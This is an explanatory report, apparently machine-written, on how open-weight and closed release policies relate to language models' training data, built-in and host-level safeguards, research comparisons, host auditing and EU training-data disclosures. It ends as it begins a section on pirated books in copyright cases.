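# How the release policy of language models affects their training data, content and safety

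## What a release policy is and how it can affect a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants and many search tools run on these models. A release policy is a developer's decision about which parts of a model others may have (weights, data, code, or only a hosted service) and on what terms. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on computers that they or their licensed partners control, and sell access. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights as files that anyone can download. A few groups also publish the text they trained on and the code they used.

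Most of the ways a release policy could affect a model are indirect, and they are hard to see without knowing how models are made. A difference between downloadable and hosted models is not necessarily due to their release policies.

### How developers make and serve a model

Building a language model begins with a corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the function is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of predictions,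 the weights hold grammar, facts, patterns of argument and some passages of the corpus word for word. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour, which is why arguments about openness tend to centre on them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to. Some developers then train it on specialised material such as code, mathematics or very long documents. The next stage is post-training, which, according to Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, uses worked examples of instructions, reasoning and safe conduct; pairs of answers with the better one marked; and simulated environments in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. Post-training strongly influences a model's tone and which requests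 it refuses.

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for loading that file at eleven Nvidia H100 processors, which then cost about $25,000 each. Someone has to host the model, which means owning or renting such machines, loading the weights and passing users' requests to them. The host can be the developer, a cloud company or any user with enough hardware and a copy of the file.

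### The range of release policies

At the closed end, the developer offers the model only as a hosted service. A current example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among eight new models that outsiders cannot download. A developer can also limit a hosted model to selected users. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November only to organisations that pass its verification programmes in cybersecurity or the life sciences, and to business customers through a security product.

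An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters outsiders can download, whether or not they can see the training data. Amazon published one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code. Examples are Apertus 1.5, from Switzerland, and the OLMo models from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle.

Terms of use also vary. Developers may use Ergo in commercial products for free, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Meta put "limited commercial terms" on the large model it opened in October 2026, but released a smaller one in August under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive software licence.

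Many companies call all of this "open source", but in software that term implies that others can inspect and rebuild the whole thing, which weights alone do not allow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term.

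Developers decide separately whether to release a model's weights, data and code. Zingg and colleagues sorted well-known models by all three decisions as of October 2026. They used "pipeline" to mean the code and documentation that show how a developer built a model.

| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples given by Zingg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
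| Closed | Either or both open | Either or both open | No notable example |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Ai2's OLMo, Apertus 1.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

The empty row means that no notable developer publishes its training corpus while keeping its weights private. Anyone who wants to study a well-known training corpus is therefore limited to those of models with open weights.

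The "open data" category is also loosely defined. Zingg and colleagues include developers that publish a large portion of their data, or a list of web addresses precise enough to reassemble most of it, although the pages can change or vanish. Nvidia withholds some of Nemotron 3's data because it lacks the right to redistribute it. A published corpus may also contain text that another, closed model wrote.

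### Where release policy can act

Publishing a model's weights does not change them. If a developer offers a model as a service and then releases the identical file, the same input under the same settings still produces the same probabilities for the next token. The training data is also unchanged, and the model keeps any trained habit of refusing. If users who download it get noticeably different answers, the cause is how they run it. They may be running it without a filter or the standing instructions that the service added to every conversation. They may also be using a compressed copy. Storing Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight, for example, halves the memory it needs, but Solaiman and colleagues note that compression can reduce performance somewhat.

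A release policy therefore has to work through something other than the act of publishing. A developer who expects to publish a model may train it differently. The policy also governs what the developer discloses, and it determines whether a host with its own safeguards stands between the model and its users and whether other people can alter the model afterwards.

A release policy can affect a model through the developer's expectations. A developer who plans to publish a corpus has reason to be careful about what goes into it, because anyone will be able to search it for copyrighted books or personal details. Zingg and colleagues argue that this legal exposure may make such developers more restrictive, which would reduce performance somewhat, since owners of good proprietary text seldom agree to its publication. Their argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how much corpora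 actually differ. It also applies much less to developers that publish only weights, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, because they can keep their corpora as private as OpenAI does.

Expecting to publish weights creates a different pressure, toward putting more safety training into the model itself. Meta's open-weight release of October 2026, Muse Spark Open, is a clear example. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that Meta gave the model additional safety post-training because it would have to withstand misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The same announcement says that it shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. The prospect of publication changed the post-training, but there is no sign that it changed the corpus. According to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), Meta's public promise to open the model came five days after the company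 had launched it closed.

Disclosing training data changes what outsiders can learn about a model. If the corpus is published, a researcher can look up whether a given novel or exam question is in it, instead of having to infer the answer from company statements, lawsuits or the model's own output. The same fault is therefore easier to find in an open corpus than in a closed one, so a count of known faults can make open models look worse than they are. Zingg and colleagues conclude that even with full disclosure, users have no practical way to confirm that published weights came from the published data, because training twice on the same data does not give the same weights and very few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

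Some safeguards are built into a model, and others are run by its host. A model-level safeguard is a safety behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, so it is included when the weights are copied. A system-level safeguard is something the host runs around the model, such as a filter on questions or answers, a check on who holds the account, or monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. Hosted products usually combine both kinds. Meta attributed its hosted Muse Spark's refusal of requests about biological and chemical weapons to filtering of pretraining data, safety-focused post-training and system-level guardrails. The first two affect the weights, while the guardrails stay with the host.

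As Solaiman and colleagues point out, a host can monitor traffic, cap the number of requests and block users. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone runs on their own computer. People who download a model can add a filter, but nobody can make them keep it. Release choices can matter a lot even when users don't download the model. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general product, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so a biologist could get an answer from Mythos to a question that Fable refuses.

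Outside platforms also host open-weight models. Seven were already selling access to Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A tester who uses an open-weight model through such a platform may be testing the platform's filters along with the model. A test that compares a downloaded model with a commercial chatbot compares a model alone with a whole system, so a difference in their refusals may be weak evidence of how either developer trained its weights.

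Once the weights are public, other people can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. This takes a small fraction of the data and computing power of the original training. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. Some derivatives serve a particular language or country. BgGPT, for example, is a Bulgarian model that continues the training of Google's Gemma 2. The original developer doesn't control any of these versions and can't recall the released weights.

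Hosted models also change, and hosts sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, but the host decides what is allowed. A host can also replace the model behind a service without telling anyone. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner alters it, so a researcher can use it to repeat an experiment a year later more reliably than with a hosted model.

A model can also affect its release policy. A developer may test a finished model and use the results to decide whether to publish it, as Meta did when it checked Muse Spark Open against the release thresholds in its safety framework. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety as a general rule. The test for publishing a model's weights ought to be harder than the test for hosting it, so the same model could reasonably pass the hosting test and fail the publication test. A host can count its own filters toward the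 result, while Zingg and colleagues hold that a developer about to publish weights must assume that an adversary will tamper with them.

A model's capabilities can also affect whether its developer publishes it, which complicates every comparison between open and closed models. If developers hold back the models that score highest on tests of knowledge about making pathogens, the published models will have lower scores, even though publication removed none of that knowledge.

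### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three American companies with the best-known chatbots, "generally keep their most advanced" models closed. Their November releases fit that description, as all were available only as hosted services. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

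The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai have built their reach abroad by releasing open-weight models, as has the French developer Mistral. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with most of their data. In a comparison of current models, Amazon (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as open-weight.

Several large developers release both open-weight and closed models. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 but not those of Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. Google offers the open-weight Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini models. Amazon has long sold its Nova models as a closed service and now also offers the open-weight Ergo. Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama family, which dates from 2023. It later launched Muse Spark as a closed product, then released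 the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. These companies are useful to researchers because one developer's open and closed models are likely to have more in common than two models from rival firms.

Across the industry, release policy is correlated with country and ability, so comparing the best open model with the best closed one at a given time usually also means comparing two countries and two levels of ability. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the leading closed ones are American. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index (*Open-weight models*), and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap also varies by task. In Amazon's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of software engineering, 77.9 to 75.2,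 but scores about half as high on a test of scientific work, 35.7 to 70.2.

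## How to separate the effect of release from the effect of the developer

Suppose researchers test twenty language models and find that the open-weight ones break a safety rule far more often than the closed-weight ones. They can't conclude that publishing the weights caused the difference. The two groups also differ in who trained them and where, how large and capable they are, when they came out, and what software surrounds them. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A factor related to both the supposed cause and the outcome creates a difference that the supposed cause did not.

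An invented example shows how large the error can be. Developer A's models break the rule in 20% of tests and developer B's in 70%, whether or not the weights are public.

| Invented developer | Closed models | Open models | Rule-breaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 20% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 70% |

The closed models average (9 × 20 + 1 × 70) / 10 = 25%, and the open models average (1 × 20 + 9 × 70) / 10 = 65%. The gap is 40 points, although release has no effect on any model. It equals the 50-point difference between the developers multiplied by 0.8, the difference between B's share of the open models (90%) and its share of the closed ones (10%). Asking each model more questions would make the 40-point estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the developers' effect from it. Comparing open and closed models from the same developer gives the right answer, zero, for both A and B.

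Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the more careful developer published most of its models, any harm from release could disappear from the averages.

### The capability gap

Capability is one of the better-measured confounders. The average lag of four months comes from Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average difference in score between the best open-weight model and the leading model was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

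The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score lengthens the lag to six months.

Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One benchmark can therefore show no lag where a broader measure shows half a year. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder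 for the public ones, so its general estimate of the lag may be too small. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

Differences in ability can distort a safety comparison in either direction. A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request, but it may also complete a harmful task that a weaker model attempts but fails. A researcher can match the best open model with a closed model of equal ability, but that usually means choosing an older closed model, and safety training may have changed since that model was trained.

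### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Comparing open and closed models from one developer keeps the company and country the same, and probably much of the training data and safety policy. Such pairs include Google's Gemma and Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5, and Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. The models in a pair usually still differ in size and ability. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computation to train. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

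Researchers can often find a closer match among a developer's smaller closed models. These are some of the possible pairs, with Epoch AI's capability scores:

| Developer | Closed model | Score | Open-weight model | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 2 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | 141.0 | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 2 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 144.9 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 145.8 | About 2 months |
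| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 122.5 | Gemma 2 9B | 119.5 | About 6 weeks |

GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b have almost the same score, but the intervals around these scores are 6 to 20 points wide. The models may also differ in ways that a general score doesn't capture, such as their knowledge of dangerous subjects. Meta's Muse Spark Open and its hosted Muse Spark 1.3 are a closer pair than Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark because they share a base model. A comparison between them would still include the effects of the open version's extra safety training and any other differences in post-training.

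Researchers can also send the same questions to a developer's hosted service and to a local copy of the same weights, as some have done with DeepSeek. Training, size and date are identical, so any systematic difference must come from how each copy is run. This includes filters, standing instructions, compression and settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely next token. This design can't show whether the plan to publish changed the training, because both copies come from the same training. Outsiders also can't apply it to closed-weight models.

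A researcher can also test a model before and after its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported that the company was delaying the weights while it completed safety work. A partner that saved its early results could repeat the tests on the published weights. The developer and probably the pretraining stay the same, but the safety training and surrounding software may change. Hosted models also change over time, so the researcher should test comparable models that stay closed over the same months. If refusals rose by 12 points in the published model and by 5 in the closed ones, the estimated effect of release would be 7 points, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

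With enough models, a researcher can use regression, a method that estimates several influences at once:

rule-breaking rate = *a* + *b* × open + developer + *c* × size + *d* × date + error

Here "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, and "developer" is a separate adjustment for each company. The goal is to estimate *b*, the remaining difference between open and closed models. In the invented example, *b* is 40 points without the developer adjustment and zero with it.

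With the developer adjustment, the estimate of *b* depends on the few companies that release both open and closed models, such as Google, Alibaba and Meta. A company that releases only closed models doesn't contribute directly to the estimate, because its adjustment absorbs whatever is distinctive about its models. Size is also hard to adjust for, because closed developers often don't disclose it. For example, Epoch AI's table has no estimate of training computation for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro.

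Controlling for more variables can make an estimate of the effect of release worse. For example, if a developer adds safety training because it plans to publish a model, adjusting for the amount of safety training removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

### Faults in the measurements

Researchers comparing a pair of models also need to be sure they are testing the models they think they are. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied how often hosted models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which programs query hosted models), recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, and looked for shifts in the averages. They flagged nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks and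 eleven across 71 endpoints at another, Chutes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Fireworks hosts open-weight models, so a researcher who rents access to one may lose the stability of a downloaded copy.

Most chat services cause a similar problem by hiding the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, name Claude as one of the few closed models whose developer publishes any of the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Anyone testing Grok on X at the time could have mistaken the effect of the prompt for a trait of the model.

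Third-party hosts may also serve compressed copies of open-weight models to save money, which can make a model look weaker than the version its developer published. Downloaded compressed copies can also be faulty, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents some in public registries that don't work at all.

Tests of agents involve another program, which lets the model use tools and take many steps toward a goal. If the closed model runs in its developer's own agent software and the open model runs in software the researcher wrote, the scores also reflect the software. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which even a simple tool, a calculator, made a system better at arithmetic than the language model alone.

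Researchers often use a second language model, or a program that searches for certain words, to score thousands of answers. Michaelov and colleagues describe all the automatic methods as brittle and noisy. Errors that affect every model equally may not distort a comparison much, but a program that searches for "I can't help with that" will miss refusals worded differently, and the wording may vary between developers' models. One remedy is to have people score a sample of answers from each developer without knowing which model wrote them.

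### Testing which model a host is running

Researchers can detect some of these faults from the answers alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether a host serves the model it names. The auditor takes a set of prompts, such as 25 passages from Wikipedia to continue, and collects several answers to each from the host and from a trusted reference copy. The auditor then measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculates a distance:

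distance = similarity within reference answers + similarity within host answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model under the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. To allow for chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the host is running something different.

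Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by compressing them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median probability of detecting the alteration was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are too old to show which hosts are reliable now. Liang, a co-author of the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not know of the work before publication.

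The same distance measure provides some evidence that the developer affects a model's text. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, eight open-weight and five closed, and found that models from the same family usually wrote more similar text than models of the same size. However, some generations of GPT were far apart.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the check much cheaper by asking models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others. An audit sends five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. The method runs a standard statistical test on each question and combines the results so that a strong difference on one question isn't lost among weak ones. The benchmark covered 16 open and closed models. For the four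 models that Miao and colleagues costed, an audit cost less than five US cents and reached the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time. A changed system prompt or setting can also cause a failed test, so failure doesn't prove that the host swapped the model.

The reference an auditor can trust depends on release policy. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this and checks where a host's answers rank among those of the local copy. For a closed model, the auditor has to use the developer's service as the reference, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) allows. That can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that changes the model for everyone. Detecting such a change requires comparing the service's answers with its past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)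 does so with prompts on which the model is nearly tied between possible next tokens, so that a small change to the model can alter the answer. The paper tested the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

Compression remains hard to detect in some models. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier separated compressed copies of Llama 3 70B from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the 8B version. Cryptographic methods can provide much stronger guarantees by having the host commit to a record of the model's internal calculations, but they need the host's cooperation, which a suspect host is unlikely to give.

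### Whether to use closed models in research

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour. Researchers can't be sure a model stays the same between tests, or repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model. They also can't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters, prompts and tools around it.

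Researchers often have only the text of a closed model's answers. To test whether a model understands that someone could stuff a sweater with leaves to make a pillow, but not with water, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water". Many hosted services don't provide these probabilities. Asking the model a question instead is a different task, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that such questions can favour larger, more heavily fine-tuned models, which could make closed models look better than they are.

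Studying only open models leaves out the strongest systems, as well as products that hundreds of millions of people use. Michaelov and colleagues respond that researchers shouldn't accept claims of superior performance without evidence that these problems have been dealt with. That objection is fair for a single score, but weaker against an 8-point gap measured across many benchmarks over five months. A study of open models alone would probably miss some of what the best systems can do.

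Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. One success can show that a task is possible, and a mathematical proof can be checked no matter what wrote it. Closed products are also legitimate subjects for studies of harm or of AI's effects on people. A researcher can report that a hosted chatbot gave dangerous instructions on a particular day, but attributing this to the model's training, let alone to its release policy, requires more access. Developers could help by offering fixed versions for long periods and by hosting models without the surrounding system. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that provided both lasting access to exact versions and assurances that users could trust.

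Open weights solve many of these problems, but they don't rule out that a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

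## What disclosures and court records say about training data

For most models, open-weight or closed, outsiders have to learn about the training data from developers' disclosures and from lawsuits. Until recently, the disclosures were too short to compare. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI described GPT-5's training data only very briefly when it launched the model in August 2025, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 that November. The European Union now requires developers of both kinds of model to answer the same questions about training data.

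### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a standard template. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from this one, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a company that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

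The template covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers first choose a size band for each type of data. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Developers then answer questions about public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, users' data, synthetic data (text, images or other material generated by AI) and any other sources. In the last part, they explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

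How much detail a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from. A large company must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, measured by how much content it took from each. For licensed material, it only has to disclose that it has licences and which types of content they cover. The Commission allowed this to protect trade secrets, and for the same reason developers don't have to reveal what share of the data came from each source.

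These limits make the summaries hard to use for close comparisons. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that a company that licensed one small archive would tick the same box as one that trained mostly on licensed text. Most modern models also fall in the top band for training data size. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same text band as Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody outside the companies checks whether the answers are true.

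### Two pairs of models, field by field

The summaries are still useful for comparing open and closed models from one developer. Meta described the data for the closed Muse Spark in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and the data for the open-weight Muse Glimmer in a model card, which Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* reproduces. Google filed two summaries, both titled *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), one for the closed Gemini 3 Pro family and one for the open-weight Gemma 4 family.

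| Field | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open-weight) | Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Public datasets; public Facebook and Instagram posts | "Publicly available data" | Educational, government, legal and research material | Same wording as Gemini |
| Private data | Licensed data and other third-party data | Data provided by third parties | Education, scientific reasoning and mathematics | Same wording |
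| Web crawling | Yes, with a link to a page about Meta's crawlers | No separate statement | Public websites, with a link to a list of crawlers | Same wording |
| Users' data | Interactions with the model; Facebook and Instagram | Information from Meta's products and services | Google products, including chats with Gemini | Same wording |
| Synthetic data | From an unnamed collection of AI models | Examples about handling private information; distilled from Muse Spark | From Gemini 3 models and internal models | Same wording |
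| Date given | Collection up to June 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of 4 January 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 |

Meta described the two models' data in almost the same words. For both, it listed public data, third-party data and information from its own products, "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". The dates differ, but they refer to different things. A knowledge cutoff is roughly when a model's knowledge of events ends, and a developer can keep collecting post-training examples after that. Meta also updated Muse Spark's summary in July, three months after the launch, so the summary may cover data that was not used to train the first version.

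Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights without revealing much more about the model's training data. NVIDIA's page for the model, which it offers as a trial service, lists the names and sizes of the datasets as undisclosed (NVIDIA, 2026).

Google changed little between its two documents except the names and release dates. In the Gemma document, it explained how website owners can keep their pages out of training for Gemini but didn't mention Gemma there, which suggests it reused the text. Seroter (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, wrote that Google built Gemma 4 from the same research as Gemini 3, which makes a shared approach to data plausible but doesn't establish it.

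Both pairs are evidence that a developer uses the same kinds of sources for its open and closed models, but much weaker evidence that the corpora match. A phrase like "publicly available web documents" could describe two collections with few pages in common. Google also uses one document for five Gemma models of different sizes.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI gave more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), although the model is closed. It named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and its own crawler, GPTBot, but described the sites it crawled only by type, such as patent databases, government resources and document-sharing services. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had listed the specific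 websites it crawled, even though the template asks for them. It also found that most developers that used Common Crawl didn't identify which version, so outsiders can't look up the pages.

Open and closed models are both commonly trained on code. OpenAI lists source code among Astra's training data, and Google lists software code for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. Neither company says which projects the code came from.

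Developers are also vague about material they license or buy. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI added its own option, "other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that its broader partnerships may include access to private archives. In its documentation for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) reported pretraining on public data and proprietary third-party datasets, but didn't name any of them. By contrast, according to Maynard, the developers of three European or fully open models (Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3) reported no commercial licences, no crawling of their own and no users' data.

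Developers differ more clearly in their use of users' data, but the difference doesn't follow release policy, because a company with a popular chat service has this data whether or not it publishes its models. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU adults' public posts and comments and on people's questions to its chatbot. Meta had paused an earlier plan in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, unless users opt out. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, may also use a small amount of user input when it writes examples for post-training.

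Even a direct question about users can get misleading answers, because companies answer it at different stages of a model's release. OpenAI reported that it hadn't trained Astra on users' interactions with it, but filed its summary the day before launch, when the public hadn't yet used the model. Meta reported that it had trained Muse Spark on such interactions, in a summary it updated after the model had been available for three months.

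Developers also pay people to create training data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals on examples of office work, and Google lists data that comes directly from its workforce. DeepSeek's research team produces question-and-answer pairs. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data but also used other companies' models that it didn't name.

### What the grades measure

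The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin keeps a public list of the summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The 2 December 2026 version lists 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing, up from 39 and 20 in August. The missing summaries include the one for open-weight gpt-oss, although OpenAI released the model three days after the duty to publish summaries began. Summaries are also missing for closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

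"Missing" means that the Lab thinks a model needs a summary but couldn't find one. Its assessment is preliminary, and some summaries are hard to find because developers post them on obscure pages. The count may also be too low, since Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi models appear on neither list.

The Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method, which uses 242 checks. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce a copyright.

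| Model | What the developer publishes | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Weights, data and code | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Weights, data and code | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Weights and much of the data | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted service only | C+ | C |
| Gemma 4 | Weights | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted service only | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Hosted service only | C | D+ |
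| Muse Spark | Hosted service at launch | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer | Weights | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Weights | D+ | D+ |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 have identical grades, and so do Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer. In both pairs, the quality of disclosure depends on the developer. Publishing weights alone doesn't reliably improve disclosure. DeepSeek-V4 has a lower transparency grade than any of the closed models here, and Microsoft's Phi-4, another open-weight model, got a D and an F. Developers that publish their data do better, partly because they have little left to withhold.

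A grade measures how fully a document describes the training data, so a developer can earn a good one with any kind of data. A company that trained on pirated books and described them fully would score better than one that trained only on licensed books and described them vaguely. Documents with similar overall grades can also have different gaps. In July, AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta 86% for transparency about users' data but 16% for synthetic and other data. In August, the lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave scores of 45% and 78% in the same categories.

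A broader comparison of companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It scored 13 developers on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. The five with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. However, three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half. The open group owed its lead to AI21 Labs and to IBM, which scored 95 out of 100. With so few companies, the difference in averages reflects IBM's score more than any effect of publishing weights.

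### Books and the courts

The European template has no separate question about books. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no developer had mentioned any of the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Much of what the public knows about books in commercial training data comes from American copyright cases. Several of these cases concern shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and papers. Two of the largest are Library Genesis (LibGen) and Anna's Archive.

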